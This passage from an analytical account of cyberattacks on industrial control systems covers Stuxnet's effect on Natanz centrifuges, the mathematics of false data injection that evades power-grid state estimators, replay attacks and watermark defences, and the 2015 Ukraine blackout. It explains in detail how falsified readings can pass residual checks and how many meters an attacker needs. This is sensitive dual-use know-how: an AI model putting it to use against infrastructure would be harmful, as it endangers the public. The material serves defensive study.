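The damage estimate depends on observations that Stuxnet could not alter. IAEA inspectors visited Natanz, had cameras there, and published quarterly counts of its centrifuges. Daily Alert's *Iran's Natanz Nuclear Facility Recovered Quickly from Stuxnet Cyberattack* (2011), a digest of a Washington Post report, says that UN officials watched Iran dismantle more than 10% of the plant's 9,000 centrifuges over six months.

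Albright and his co-authors, at the Institute for Science and International Security (ISIS) in Washington, used the quarterly counts to follow the trouble. The number of installed centrifuges peaked at 8,692 in November 2009. One section of the plant, module A26, stood out:

| IAEA data for | Cascades in A26 enriching uranium | State of the others |
|---|---|---|
| June 2009 | 12 of 18 | 6 under vacuum without gas |
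| August 2009 | 10 of 18 | 8 under vacuum without gas |
| November 2009 | 6 of 18 | 12 under vacuum without gas |
| February 2010 | 6 of 18 | 11 disconnected |

The 11 disconnected cascades held 1,804 centrifuges, but staff can disconnect a centrifuge that still works. Albright and colleagues estimated that Iran had decommissioned and replaced about 1,000 centrifuges around the turn of the year, and inferred that these had failed. Officials close to the IAEA put normal failures at up to 10% a year. At that rate, the whole plant would have lost about 220 centrifuges in three months, so a loss of 1,000 would be far above normal.

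The evidence linking the centrifuge losses to Stuxnet is circumstantial but fairly strong. The code contains the IR-1 centrifuge's nominal frequency, and the top speed it commanded is close to the limit that the aluminium rotor can withstand. The timing fits the 2009 version. The version that changed rotor speeds could also synchronise up to six cascades, or 984 centrifuges, which is close to the estimated loss, though that may be a coincidence.

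The centrifuges in A26 may have failed because they came from a bad batch, although this would not explain why they ran for so long first. The neighbouring module, A24, showed no comparable damage, either because Stuxnet did not infect it or because staff replaced broken machines before the inspectors' next count. Albright and colleagues could not confirm that Natanz used the types of frequency converter that Stuxnet looked for. Langner adds that outsiders do not know how many controllers were infected, and that the problems of 2009 could in theory have had a cause other than Stuxnet.

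Iranian officials gave conflicting accounts of the damage. Ahmadinejad said in November 2010 that software had caused problems in a limited number of centrifuges, while Ali Akbar Salehi, the head of Iran's atomic agency, said his staff had caught the virus before it did any harm. Both men had reasons to play down the damage. By February 2011, the three ISIS researchers wrote with more confidence than in their first report. They called the effect of the attack significant, according to Dawn's *Stuxnet rattled Iran but atom work goes on* (2011). The figure of about 1,000 is still best understood as an estimate of how many centrifuges Iran replaced during an abnormal period. Stuxnet is the most likely cause of many of the failures.

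The evidence above concerns only the speed version. Nobody has produced a comparable estimate for the pressure version, which used the more elaborate deception, and McDonald and colleagues say its success remains unknown.

### How much Stuxnet delayed the programme

Langner estimates that Stuxnet set back Iran's nuclear programme by two years. ISIS concluded more modestly in a draft report, quoted by Daily Alert, that Stuxnet delayed the centrifuge programme at Natanz in 2010 and helped to slow its expansion but "did not stop it or even delay the continued buildup of low-enriched uranium".

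The production figures support ISIS's claim about the stockpile. Output of low-enriched uranium rose significantly between November 2009 and February 2010, when A26 was in its worst state, and stayed higher for months. Iran also had plenty of spare centrifuges. By Langner's count, about 4,000 were running in the summer of 2010 and another 5,000 were ready for use.

The figures do not show what Iran would have produced without the attack. The centrifuges produced far less than they were designed to, and for part of 2010 the plant used more gas for each unit of enriched uranium than before. In November 2010 Iran temporarily stopped enrichment at Natanz. *IAEA Iran Safeguards Report* (Albright, Stricker and Walrond, 2010) called the halt mysterious. Damage or an effort to remove the malware could explain it. A loss of capacity and some delay in expansion are therefore credible, but the inspectors'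 data fall well short of establishing a two-year setback to the whole programme.

Langner and ISIS agree more closely on the attackers' aim, which both think could have been a limited number of failures, spread out and hard to explain. Langner argues that destroying every running centrifuge would have exposed the attack without gaining more time, because Iran had centrifuges in reserve. On this view, hiding the cause added to the damage, because engineers would waste months looking for faults in their own machines. This is plausible, but almost any modest result would fit it, which makes it hard to call the operation a failure.

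### The end of the trusted controller

Control engineers knew that a controller could break or contain a programming error, but they generally assumed that a working controller would run the program they had loaded and report what its sensors measured. Stuxnet exploited this assumption. Langner notes that the attackers needed the controller to work flawlessly because they used it to disturb the plant.

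Stuxnet's replay used a deliberate feature of the Siemens controller, not a programming error. Siemens let software overwrite the table of input values because engineers sometimes need to test a program with simulated signals. Langner found in 2017 that the feature was still there. He argues that the lack of write protection was a serious weakness, even though it was intentional.

This is why he thought little of the usual advice after 2010 to isolate control networks, run antivirus software and install security patches. The control systems at Natanz had no internet connection. The antivirus programs that examined the 2007 copy did not recognise it. Patches correct mistakes, but the attack on the controllers used functions that worked as intended. Such measures can still make it harder for malware to reach a controller, but they do not help an operator tell whether a compromised controller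 is reporting accurate data.

Because of Stuxnet, engineers have to consider that an attacker might have falsified the controller's own data. Safety reviewers can no longer treat an alarm that runs on the controller, or a separate device whose calibration the controller can change, as an independent check on the controller.

In 2011 Langner warned that the method was generic and would work as well in a power plant or a car factory. About a decade later, he wrote that the wave of physical attacks he had feared had not come, although later malware did reuse the idea of showing operators an imitation of their plant. The replay is easy to transfer to other sites, but the rest of the pressure attack was closely tied to Natanz. Iran's changes to the number of centrifuges and stages in its cascades would alone have made the attack useless.

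## 2009 to 2015: the mathematics of false data that passes a state estimator

The pressure version of Stuxnet worked only because its developers knew the cascades at Natanz in detail. In the autumn of 2009, more than half a year before anyone recognised the malware, two groups of researchers published mathematics that applies to whole classes of plant. One group studied the state estimators of electricity grids, which compare hundreds of readings with one another. The other studied replay attacks against a controller that predicts its next readings. In both settings a computer checks the data against a model of the physics, and the researchers worked out which falsifications pass this check and which are too clumsy to do so.

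### Estimating the state of a grid

A bus is a point in a grid where lines, generators or customers connect. The voltage at each bus swings back and forth 50 or 60 times a second, and one bus can run slightly ahead of another in this cycle. Engineers express this lead as a difference in voltage angle. Power flows from the bus that is ahead to the one behind. In the simplest model, the flow on a line equals the angle difference between its two ends divided by the line's reactance, which measures how much the line opposes alternating current. Anyone who knows all the angles can therefore calculate the flow on every line.

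Most meters measure power instead of angles, and all of them are slightly wrong. A state estimator combines their readings into the most likely set of angles, using the model

z = Hx + e

Here x is the list of n unknown angles, z the list of m readings and e the list of meter errors. Each row of the matrix H gives one meter's error-free reading for any set of angles. The entries of H depend on which lines are connected and on their reactances.

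A grid normally has more meters than angles, so no set of angles matches every reading exactly. The standard estimate, written x̂, is the set with the smallest weighted sum of squared mismatches, in which accurate meters count for more:

x̂ = (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀWz

The diagonal matrix W holds the weights. The estimator then calculates what each meter would read if x̂ were correct and subtracts this from the actual reading. The difference, z − Hx̂, is the residual. If its length exceeds a threshold, the estimator reports bad data. Engineers set the threshold from the known accuracy of the meters, so that ordinary measurement errors trigger the alarm only at a small, chosen rate.

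Power engineers have used this test since about 1970 to catch broken meters. In the oldest version, the program adjusts each residual for its meter's accuracy, removes the reading with the largest result, and estimates again, repeating these steps until the test passes. Later versions handle several bad readings that mask one another.

### Three buses and three meters

A grid with three buses and a line between each pair is enough to show how the test works and how it fails. Each line has a reactance of 1. The true flows, measured as fractions of a standard amount of power, are 0.1 from bus 1 to bus 2, 0.2 from bus 1 to bus 3, and 0.1 from bus 2 to bus 3. Bus 1 generates 0.3, bus 3 consumes 0.3, and bus 2 does neither.

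If the angle at bus 1 is zero, the angles at buses 2 and 3 are −0.1 and −0.2. The three meters give three equations for two unknowns, so one equation is redundant. The angle must fall by the same amount along either route from bus 1 to bus 3, so the flows on lines 1–2 and 2–3 must add up to the flow on line 1–3.

| | Line 1–2 | Line 1–3 | Line 2–3 | Length of residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True readings | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0 |
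| One reading changed | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.029 |
| Estimate from those readings | 0.133 | 0.217 | 0.083 | |
| Two readings changed | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0 |

An attacker who changes only the first reading, to 0.15, creates a mismatch of 0.05. If the meters are equally accurate, the estimator spreads the mismatch evenly, so each of the three readings differs from its estimate by 0.017. A threshold of 0.02 on the combined size of these residuals would catch the change. But because the residuals are equal, the operators would know that a meter is wrong but not which one.

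If the attacker also lowers the third reading to 0.05, the readings agree perfectly, and the estimator calculates an angle of −0.15 at bus 2. It then overstates the flow on line 1–2 by 50% and reports half the true flow on line 2–3.

Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, proved that this works on a grid of any size. Let a be the list of changes that the attacker makes to the readings. If a = Hc for some list of angle errors c, the new estimate is x̂ + c, and the new residual is

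(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

The two Hc terms cancel, so the attack leaves the residual unchanged. If the true readings passed the test, the false ones pass too. In the example, c is an error of −0.05 at bus 2 and 0 at bus 3, which changes the readings by +0.05, 0 and −0.05.

The false readings are exactly what accurate meters would report from a grid in which bus 2 consumes 0.1, so no calculation on the three readings alone can distinguish the two cases. *Cyber–Physical Security of a Smart Grid Infrastructure* (Mo et al., 2012) explains that every detector that relies on the residual fails, because the false data leave the residual unchanged. That includes the later methods for several interacting errors, which start with the same test and look for the bad readings only after it raises an alarm.

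Control centres use the estimate to predict what would happen if another line or generator failed, as MISO did before the 2003 blackout. In the three-bus grid, an attacker could make a healthy line look overloaded, so that operators shift power onto other lines. An attacker could also hide an overload. If line 1–2 carried 0.15, similar changes could make it appear to carry a safe 0.10.

### How many meters an attacker needs

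Liu and co-authors proved that an attacker who controls any set of more than m − n meters can make some undetectable change. In the three-bus grid, m − n is 1, so any two meters are enough. In a real grid, far fewer than that bound can be enough if they are the right ones, because each bus connects to only a few others and an error in its angle affects only the meters nearby.

Liu and colleagues (2011) simulated attacks on five standard test grids, some of them modelled on parts of the Midwestern US grid of the early 1960s. The grids ranged from 9 to 300 buses, and the largest had 1,122 meters. In the first trials, the attacker controlled randomly chosen meters. With 30% of the meters, the attacker could make an undetectable change in about 60% of trials on the 300-bus grid but only about 10% on the 118-bus grid. Such a change was almost always possible with 40% of the meters on the 300-bus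 grid and 60% on the 118-bus grid.

The attack was much easier when the attacker could choose which meters to falsify. In all five grids, four meters were enough, and an ordinary computer found a suitable set for the 300-bus grid in about a tenth of a second. The number four probably comes from a bus at the end of a single line, where an error in the angle affects the meter at that bus, the meter at its neighbour and one meter at each end of the line. The resulting deception is modest, since it only makes some of the load at one bus appear to have moved to the neighbouring bus.

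An attacker who wants to introduce a specific error must compromise more meters. Shifting one chosen angle by a chosen amount without changing the others took a median of around 10 meters, and fewer than 40 for every angle in the 300-bus grid. If other angles could change too, 27 meters were enough for any angle. Shifting ten angles at once took between 55 and 140 meters. These are small fractions of the grid's 1,122 meters, but an attacker would have to falsify all of those readings consistently and at the same time.

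Liu and colleagues also considered an attacker whose false data is not a perfect match but stays within the error that the test tolerates. In the three-bus grid, with a threshold of 0.02 and otherwise perfect meters, a change of 0.03 to a single reading would pass the test and put the estimate for that line off by 0.02. This attack has a maximum size, unlike the exact one, and the maximum grows with the threshold. In the simulations it was much larger on the 300-bus grid than on the small ones. However, the researchers picked the threshold for illustration, so the absolute sizes mean little.

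### What the attacker has to know

The attacker needs the matrix H, or at least the part of it around the chosen buses. Utilities switch lines in and out for maintenance every day, and usually only the control centre has the current configuration. If the attacker's version of H is wrong, the mismatch returns. Suppose line 2–3 has a reactance of 2 in the control centre's model, but the attacker assumes 1. Raising one reading and lowering the other by 0.05 then leaves the angles around the triangle off by 0.05, the same error as changing a single meter produced. The false data must fit the model that the estimator uses, so an intruder who copies that model from the control centre is better placed than one who surveys the lines.

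The other obstacle is access, because many meters stand in guarded substations. An attacker could instead alter readings on their way to the estimator, and the servers that gather data from many sites would be an obvious place to do it. Someone who controls such a server could change many readings about as easily as a few, whereas the theory assumes that every meter is equally hard to falsify.

The result also depends on the linear model. Real flows follow the sine of the angle difference and depend on voltage levels, and many control centres use estimators that account for this. The difference hardly matters in the lightly loaded three-bus grid, where the linear falsification leaves the angles only 0.00025 out if the flows follow the sine law. If the angle differences and the falsification are five times larger, the gap grows to about 0.05. An attacker who relies on the linear model is therefore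 most likely to be caught on a heavily loaded grid, where a false estimate could also do the most harm.

Nonlinear estimators can also be deceived, though it is harder. Suppose h(x) gives the readings that a nonlinear model predicts for the state x. To shift the estimate from x̂ to x̂ + c, the attacker can add h(x̂ + c) − h(x̂) to the readings. The estimator can then fit the falsified readings at x̂ + c exactly as well as it fitted the true ones at x̂. These changes depend on the current state, so the attacker has to know the estimate near the chosen buses and update the falsification as that estimate changes. Liu and colleagues mention a 2010 attack by Sandberg, Teixeira and Johansson that falsifies one power flow under the nonlinear model and needs less knowledge of the grid than their own targeted attacks. *Targeted False Data Injection Attacks Against AC State Estimation Without Network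 Parameters* (2021) covers attackers who do not have the line data.

The three researchers later became more cautious in their claims about the danger. In 2009 they wrote that errors might grow in the programs that use the estimate and have catastrophic effects. In 2011 they concluded that practical constraints strictly limit such attacks, which "do not pose immediate threats to our power grids". They also noted that experienced operators might spot the anomaly. In the three-bus grid, an operator who knows that bus 2 has no customers would wonder why it suddenly appears to consume a third as much power as bus 3 used to.

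The later assessment has held up. Stuxnet and Industroyer, MITRE's examples of manipulation of view, did not use coordinated false measurements of this kind. Undetected cases may exist, but grid attackers after 2009 also had simpler methods that worked.

### Protecting a basic set of meters

A defender can use the same algebra to choose which meters to protect. If the meters that an attacker cannot alter are enough to determine all the angles, any error in the angles would show up in at least one protected reading, so the attacker cannot make an undetectable change. Engineers call such a group of meters a basic set. It needs at least n meters, because with fewer protected, the attacker controls more than m − n meters and can always find an undetectable change.

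Two protected meters are enough for the three-bus grid. If the readings of 0.1 on line 1–2 and 0.2 on line 1–3 are trustworthy, line 2–3 must carry 0.1, and any other reading from the third meter is false. Protecting two meters therefore also identifies which reading is false.

On the 300-bus grid, a basic set is about 300 of the 1,122 meters, more than a quarter. That is a lot to secure, so Mo et al. pose the task as finding the smallest sufficient set. A utility that cannot afford to protect the full set can still make an attack harder. Sandberg et al. proposed an index of the least effort needed to falsify a given measurement without detection, which shows where protecting one more meter would help most.

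A phasor measurement unit measures the voltage angle at a bus directly and stamps it with the time from a shared clock, so the control centre can compare distant buses at the same instant. Before 2009, researchers had proposed adding these units because some ordinary readings had no backup. If only one meter provides a piece of information, the estimate matches its reading, the residual stays at zero, and the test cannot reveal an error. A well-placed phasor unit adds a measurement to check that reading against.

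The unit helps against an attacker only if the attacker cannot change its reading. In the three-bus grid, a unit at bus 2 would report −0.1 while the falsified power readings implied −0.15. But the unit only adds one more row to H, so an attacker who could change its reading would subtract 0.05 from that too, and all the readings would agree again.

In 2010, Kosut and others proposed combining the readings with historical knowledge of which states are likely, so that a load at a bus that has never had one counts as evidence of tampering even if the residual is zero. Detectors that learn normal behaviour from past data extend this idea, but researchers later found ways to deceive them too. The approach has difficulty detecting false data that keeps the load within its ordinary range, and it may raise a false alarm when a real but unusual event occurs.

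### Why a replay passes

A grid estimator of this kind uses measurements from one moment at a time. In many plants, the controller also uses a model of how the process changes. Its estimator, usually a Kalman filter, predicts the next reading from the current estimate and the last command, then corrects the estimate using the residual, the difference between the predicted reading and the one received. The usual detector adds up the squared residuals over a recent period and raises an alarm if the total is too high.

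In *Secure control against replay attacks*, Mo and Sinopoli (2009) worked out when a recording passes this test even though its readings have nothing to do with the current commands. Their attacker replays recorded readings while sending harmful commands, as Stuxnet did, but does not know the plant's equations, only that it runs in a steady state.

Suppose a controller holds a tank's level near 60 by adjusting a pump. When the playback of yesterday's readings begins, the filter's estimate is still based on today's readings, so the residual is slightly off. The filter corrects its estimate towards the recorded level. The controller calculates its commands from that estimate, so they drift towards yesterday's commands. Once both have settled, they repeat what they did during the recording. The residuals then match yesterday's, and the detector raises an alarm no more often than on a normal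 day.

A replay passes the detector if repeated multiplication by the matrix (A + BL)(I − KC) makes any discrepancy shrink. Here A describes how the process develops by itself, B the effect of commands, C what the sensors measure, K the strength of the filter's corrections, and L the controller's response to the estimate. I is the identity matrix. If the discrepancy grows instead, the detector is almost certain to catch the replay. A control loop can work well in normal operation and still have a matrix that makes discrepancies grow, so some plants would expose a replay without any special protection.

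In a single-variable example, Mo et al. obtain a value of 0.032, which means that only about 3% of the discrepancy remains after each step and almost none after two. They set the detector to a false-alarm rate of 1%, and during the replay it raised alarms no more often than that.

### A secret signal in the commands

Mo and Sinopoli propose adding a small random amount to every command and keeping a record of it. The tank's controller might run the pump slightly faster or slower than necessary, by an unpredictable amount, and the true level responds. A replayed recording lacks the response to the current random changes, so the filter's predictions no longer match it. The residual grows and stays large as long as the replay lasts. Later papers call the signal a physical watermark, by analogy with the hidden marks that identify a film's owner.

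The signal makes control worse because it changes a command that the controller had already calculated to be the best. Engineers measure control performance by a cost that combines how far the process strays from its target and how much effort the controller spends. *Active Detection against Replay Attack*, by Liu, Mo and Johansson, shows that the added cost and the expected increase in the detector's total under replay are both proportional to the signal's variance. A weaker signal therefore degrades control less but also makes a replay harder to detect.

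The secret signal can make control much worse. The controller in the one-variable example appears from its settings to give equal weight to error and effort. The formula implies that a secret signal as strong as the process's own random disturbances would more than double the combined measure of error and effort. An operator can use a weaker signal and wait longer, because evidence accumulates over successive readings faster than chance variation does. But the attack continues in the meantime, and a detector that needs an hour is too slow for the tank that overflows in 40 minutes.

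For a plant with several inputs, designers can calculate the disturbance that best reveals an attack for a given loss of control performance, or the one that minimises that loss for a given level of detection. If the disturbance takes independent random values at each step, the best one pushes all the inputs in one fixed combination and varies only in strength. Later work also shaped the disturbance over time to concentrate it at the most useful frequencies.

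Much of the later research tried to reduce the loss of control performance caused by the added signal. *Secure networked control systems against replay attacks without injecting authentication noise* (2015) replaces the signal with a check for changes in the frequency content of the data, which applies to plants whose communication channel already adds noise. *Co-Design of Watermarking and Robust Control* (2022) describes how to design the controller and the signal together instead of adding the signal to a finished controller. Other researchers apply a secret transformation to each sensor's output and undo it at the receiving end, which does not reduce control performance. Like message authentication, this does not help if the reading is already false at the sensor.

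The evidence for secret signals comes mostly from simulation. Chabukswar, Mo and Sinopoli applied the method to models of a chemical plant and a simplified power system in *Detecting integrity attacks on SCADA systems*, and Mo and colleagues (2014) tested a later version, also in simulation. The replay attack has been easier to demonstrate on equipment. *Attack models and scenarios for networked control systems* illustrates it, among other attacks, on a laboratory process with four water tanks and a wireless network. Most designs for secret signals also require an accurate model of the plant, which is expensive to obtain, but an algorithm described by Liu, Mo and Johansson learns the model while it generates the signal.

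### Attackers who edit the readings

The secret signal works against attackers who replace the readings, but an attacker who edits them can leave the signal intact. Suppose that an attacker drains one unit of water a minute from the tank and adds a correction to the reported level that grows by one unit a minute. The reported level still contains the response to today's random pump changes, so the detector finds the signal it expects.

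Unlike the replay attacker, this attacker has to know how the process responds. In *Revisiting a Watermark Based Detection Scheme to Handle Cyber Physical Attacks*, Rubio-Hernán, De Cicco and García-Alfaro re-examined Mo and Sinopoli's scheme and found that it misses attackers who learn the plant's model. They proposed using several watermark signals instead of one. In *Active Detection for Exposing Intelligent Attacks in Control Systems*, Weerakkody, Ozel and colleagues consider the same kind of attacker and argue for active tests, because a passive detector can fail completely against someone who knows the model and controls enough inputs and outputs. An active defence can at least keep secret part of what the attacker needs to know.

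*Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo, 2012) gives the most general analysis. It assumes an attacker who knows everything about the plant, including its current state, and a defender with a perfect linear model. An attack is then undetectable by any method if the plant could produce the same readings in some normal condition, as the three-bus grid showed. How many attacks meet this condition depends on what the monitor uses.

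A static monitor, such as the residual test for grids, checks the readings from each moment separately. It misses the false data of Liu and colleagues, as well as every attack that acts only on the physical process, since the meters then report the disturbed state accurately and consistently. A dynamic monitor checks whether successive readings follow from one another, so a false history has to obey the laws of motion at every instant. Evading a dynamic monitor is much harder but sometimes possible. The attacker needs a disturbance whose effects cancel out at every sensor while they continue inside the plant.

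Adding a secret signal does not shrink the set of undetectable attacks further. In a linear system, the reading is the sum of the attack's contribution and the signal's, so an attack that looks normal without the signal also looks normal with it, even if the attacker does not know the signal. Pasqualetti et al. conclude that replay, which a secret signal does expose, is not the worst case. Their theorem concerns an attacker who knows everything, and few real attackers do. A secret signal is still worth considering for a plant whose likely intruder can record data but not model the process.

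Their examples show that detecting an attack depends on where the sensors are. In a model grid with three generators, the monitor measures only the first. An attacker who varies the load at two buses in a coordinated way makes the other two generators unstable while the first runs normally. In a water network with 96 junctions, 119 pipes and seven pressure sensors, the attacker takes water from a reservoir, adjusts a pump to restore the lost pressure and falsifies the readings of one sensor. The other six sensors give correct readings, which show no sign of the attack.

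On the 14-bus test grid, four false readings can deceive a static monitor. Pasqualetti and his co-authors added one measurement that the attacker could not alter, the angle of a generator's rotor. A dynamic monitor then detected any falsification of the other meters, even if the attacker controlled all of them. The rotor speeds up or slows down slightly whenever power flows change elsewhere, so the monitor can reconstruct the state of the whole grid from the rotor's movement over time. A static monitor would have needed at least 13 protected meters.

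That comparison probably makes the dynamic monitor look better than it is. The rotor's response to a distant change is faint, and in practice measurement noise and model errors would hide some of it. The detector needs a threshold that tolerates the noise and errors, which again leaves room for small falsifications. Pasqualetti and his co-authors acknowledge that an attacker can hide in the noise even where the noise-free theory rules out an undetectable attack. Still, the example suggests that a few trustworthy readings and a good model of the process could replace many protected meters.

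Detecting that some readings are false is easier than finding which ones. If attackers can falsify some pair of readings without detection, there is also a single false reading that a monitor can detect but not locate, as happened when one meter on the three-bus grid changed. In general, the defender can be sure of locating k false signals only if no undetectable attack uses 2k or fewer. Checking this directly means testing every combination of 2k signals. With 100 signals open to attack and three of them false, there are about 1.2 billion combinations of six to test. In a companion paper, Pasqualetti and colleagues show that the identification problem is computationally hard, and they offer a faster method that does not always find the answer. Operators may therefore get an alarm that some data are false without knowing which readings they can still use.

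## Ukraine, December 2015: a blinded control centre and restoration by hand

On the afternoon of December 23, 2015, intruders took over the control systems of three electricity distribution companies in Ukraine and disconnected about 225,000 customers. They were the first attackers publicly known to have caused a blackout, and they did not need false measurements that a grid's computers would accept, which researchers had studied for six years. The dispatchers, who run the grid from control rooms, at first had accurate screens but could not control them. Later they lost the screens as well. Crews drove to the substations and restored power by hand within about six hours.

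Two of the companies, Prykarpattyaoblenergo and Chernivtsioblenergo, serve regions in western Ukraine, and Kyivoblenergo serves the area around the capital. They deliver power through substations, where large switches called circuit breakers connect and disconnect the lines.

Most of the evidence comes from people who were there. A US government team interviewed staff at six Ukrainian organisations but could not independently check the technical evidence. *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure* (2016), by ICS-CERT, then the US government's response team for attacks on industrial control systems, gives the fullest account of the interviews. E-ISAC, the North American electricity industry's information-sharing centre, worked with specialists from SANS, a security training company, on *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016). They also had malware samples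 and some logs, but no recordings of network traffic during the attack. The SANS specialists were sceptical at first because utilities often blame malware for ordinary faults.

Ukraine's security service blamed Russia immediately. CISA's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, the public version of the ICS-CERT alert, has attributed the attack to Russian state actors since an update in July 2021.

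### Months of preparation

Accounts differ on when the operation began. Booz Allen Hamilton's *When the Lights Went Out* (2016) starts in May 2014, when Prykarpattyaoblenergo received malicious emails. It treats them as part of a long campaign that also reached railways, television stations, a mining company and regional archives. E-ISAC's account starts in March 2015 and estimates that the attackers had access for more than six months before the blackout. ICS-CERT calls the connection between the emails and the blackout unclear. All three power companies found the remote-access malware BlackEnergy on their networks, but the attackers could have used any similar program.

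The intruders spent the time collecting staff passwords and studying the control systems. Each company used a different program to manage its grid, so the intruders had to learn three. They also prepared corrupted firmware (a device's built-in software) for communication equipment in the substations. E-ISAC is highly confident that they tested their tools beforehand, probably on their own equipment.

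During these months the dispatchers had their normal view and full control, but there were signs of the intrusion in the computer accounts. At one company the attackers created new accounts with special privileges, and ICS-CERT notes that monitoring for such changes would have alerted administrators weeks before the blackout. Anyone with a user name and password could connect to the control networks from outside, so requiring a second proof of identity would have made the stolen passwords much less useful.

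Only one of the six organisations followed ICS-CERT's recommended practices for monitoring control networks, and it was not among the three that lost power. This is weak evidence that monitoring helped, because two organisations that did not follow the practices also avoided a blackout.

### Breakers opening on working screens

The attackers' first known step that afternoon was to schedule the backup power supply of one company's main data centre to shut off several hours later. They did this half an hour before any breaker opened, while the dispatchers could still see and operate everything.

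The first breaker opened at 3:30 p.m. *Ukraine Cyber-Induced Power Outage* (Whitehead, Owens and colleagues, 2017) puts the attack on the second company one minute later and the attack on the third at about 4:00. The order in which the companies were attacked is less certain. Idaho National Laboratory places Prykarpattyaoblenergo last, but *Inside the Ukrainian hack that put U.S. grid on high alert* (Sobczak and Behr, 2016) reports that the lights went out first in that company's territory.

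According to Idaho National Laboratory, the attackers took over the dispatchers' workstations at Chernivtsioblenergo and Prykarpattyaoblenergo. They moved the cursor and opened one breaker after another, while the dispatchers' keyboards and mice did not respond. The dispatchers could watch every step, and some filmed it. At Kyivoblenergo, the attackers instead sent commands to the control server from their own computer. The dispatchers there presumably saw breakers change state without the cursor moving.

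This was close to a pure loss of control. Like the operator in the earlier tank example who can see the water rising but cannot close the valve, the dispatchers knew which lines were losing power but could not stop it. They could still make phone calls, at least at first.

Whitehead and colleagues report that at 4:10 staff at one company disabled the administrator account that the attackers were using, but the attackers continued with a second one. The staff then shut down the entire SCADA system and finally the remote connection. At one company, employees cut off remote access in time to save a single substation. The whole attack took about an hour.

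Shutting down SCADA stopped the intruders, but it also cut off the dispatchers' readings. The companies therefore caused part of that afternoon's blindness themselves, a reasonable choice while the intruders could still open more breakers. E-ISAC recommends that utilities prepare a quick way to suspend commands from computers they no longer trust. If this did not interrupt the readings, dispatchers could stop an intruder and still see the grid. E-ISAC also suggests allowing each workstation to control only part of the grid, so that one hijacked workstation could not black out a whole region.

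### How the dispatchers lost their screens

E-ISAC attributes the blackout entirely to the opened breakers. The loss of view only delayed the recovery. SANS Institute's *Confirmation of a Coordinated Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid*, published two weeks after the attack, explains that a distribution grid keeps delivering electricity until something opens a breaker, which is why its author had seen many SCADA systems fail temporarily without any customer losing power. The article also said that the attackers had blinded the dispatchers. This was true of the later stages, but interviews in Ukraine then established that the dispatchers had watched the first stage on working screens.

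The most lasting damage was to the communication converters, which translate signals between substation equipment and the network. The attackers overwrote the converters' firmware, a tactic E-ISAC calls "blowing the bridges", and even the manufacturer could not repair the devices. A control centre could neither see nor operate equipment connected through a disabled converter, even from an undamaged workstation. Someone had to go to the substation with a replacement, which makes this a loss of view in MITRE's sense.

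The attackers also ran KillDisk, a program that erases files and damages the part of a disk that a computer needs to start. They used it on the computers of managers and of finance, personnel and control-room staff. Once a workstation failed, the dispatcher lost its display and could not issue commands from it. In at least one case KillDisk also destroyed a display built into an RTU, so a crew at that substation would have had no working local screen either.

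According to ICS-CERT, allowing only approved programs to run would have blocked KillDisk and so kept more screens working. E-ISAC points out that this measure would not have prevented the blackout, because the attackers opened the breakers with software the companies had approved.

The interrupted backup power made the wiping worse. ICS-CERT explains that KillDisk took full effect only when the infected computer restarted, and a power cut forces a restart. Sobczak and Behr report that one control centre lost its backup supply at 6 p.m. and could not reboot, which left its staff blind. Whitehead and colleagues report that the attackers had set Kyivoblenergo's servers to lose backup power. If this was the same event, it came late in the outage, because Kyivoblenergo had reconnected all its customers by 6:56 p.m. The Center for Infrastructure Protection & Homeland Security (2016), at George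 Mason University, reports that two control centres lost their backup power.

The attacks disrupted both internal calls and calls from customers. The attackers cut the backup power to the telephone exchange at Prykarpattyaoblenergo. ICS-CERT reports that one company, which it does not name, lost all internal calls to its regional offices and substations. Dispatchers there could not ring a substation to ask what the equipment showed. Thousands of automated calls also tied up at least one call centre, so customers could not get through. Kyivoblenergo at first recorded this as a technical failure.

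E-ISAC initially thought that the flood of calls was meant to hide the extent of the blackout from dispatchers, but later thought the attackers more likely wanted to frustrate customers. Kyivoblenergo said that the calls slowed its response. Its displays were off, and without customers' reports it did not know where the power was out. In the 2003 blackout, FirstEnergy's operators had eventually learned from outside telephone calls what their failed alarms did not show, and the flood of calls removed a similar source of information for Kyivoblenergo.

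None of these accounts describes a false display, such as a replay of normal readings. Idaho National Laboratory lists 21 techniques that the attackers probably used, including blocked readings and blocked commands, but not falsified readings. Falsified readings cannot be ruled out for every substation because network recordings are missing, but the attackers would have gained little from a normal-looking screen while whole towns were dark.

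The victims in Ukraine understood what was happening much sooner than those of Stuxnet. Engineers at Natanz may have spent months looking for faults in their own centrifuges, whereas Ukrainian staff were disabling the intruders' account 40 minutes after the first breaker opened. Idaho National Laboratory dates full comprehension of the attack to two months later, when the US government published its alert. That date is fair for the outside world, but the people in the control rooms understood the attack far earlier.

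### Customers, substations and hours

The usual figure for the outage is ICS-CERT's, about 225,000 customers. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Compromise of a power grid in eastern Ukraine* gives more than 230,000 residents, and E&E News, an American energy news service, gives nearly 250,000 homes and businesses. A customer is usually a household or a business rather than a single resident, so the number of people without power was probably well above 225,000.

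Whitehead and colleagues put the lost load at more than 130 megawatts, or roughly 0.6 kilowatts per customer. E-ISAC rates the event as minor nationally because it affected a very small share of Ukraine's electricity users for a few hours.

The substation counts are much further apart. ICS-CERT reported more than 50 in 2016, but *10 Years Since the First Ukraine Power Grid Attack*, by the industrial security company Dragos, still gives 30.

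| Source | Substations | What the number covers |
|---|---|---|
| SANS Institute | 30 | Kyivoblenergo only, from the company's own notice |
| E-ISAC | At least 27 | Taken offline at all three companies |
| Center for Infrastructure Protection & Homeland Security | About 30 | Taken offline in the whole attack |
| Dragos | 30 | Breakers opened remotely in the whole attack |
| ICS-CERT | More than 50 | Breakers operated remotely at all three companies |

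If Kyivoblenergo's own count of 30 is right, 27 cannot be the total. E-ISAC prints both numbers and suspects that 27 is too low. The later counts of 30 may be Kyivoblenergo's number applied to the whole attack. ICS-CERT's figure is the most credible total because its team spoke to all three companies. However, it covers every substation where the attackers operated breakers, and some of those may have kept part of their supply. Whitehead and colleagues also give more than 50 as the number of substations connected to the compromised dispatch centres, so ICS-CERT's figure might include some that the attackers could reach but did not switch off.

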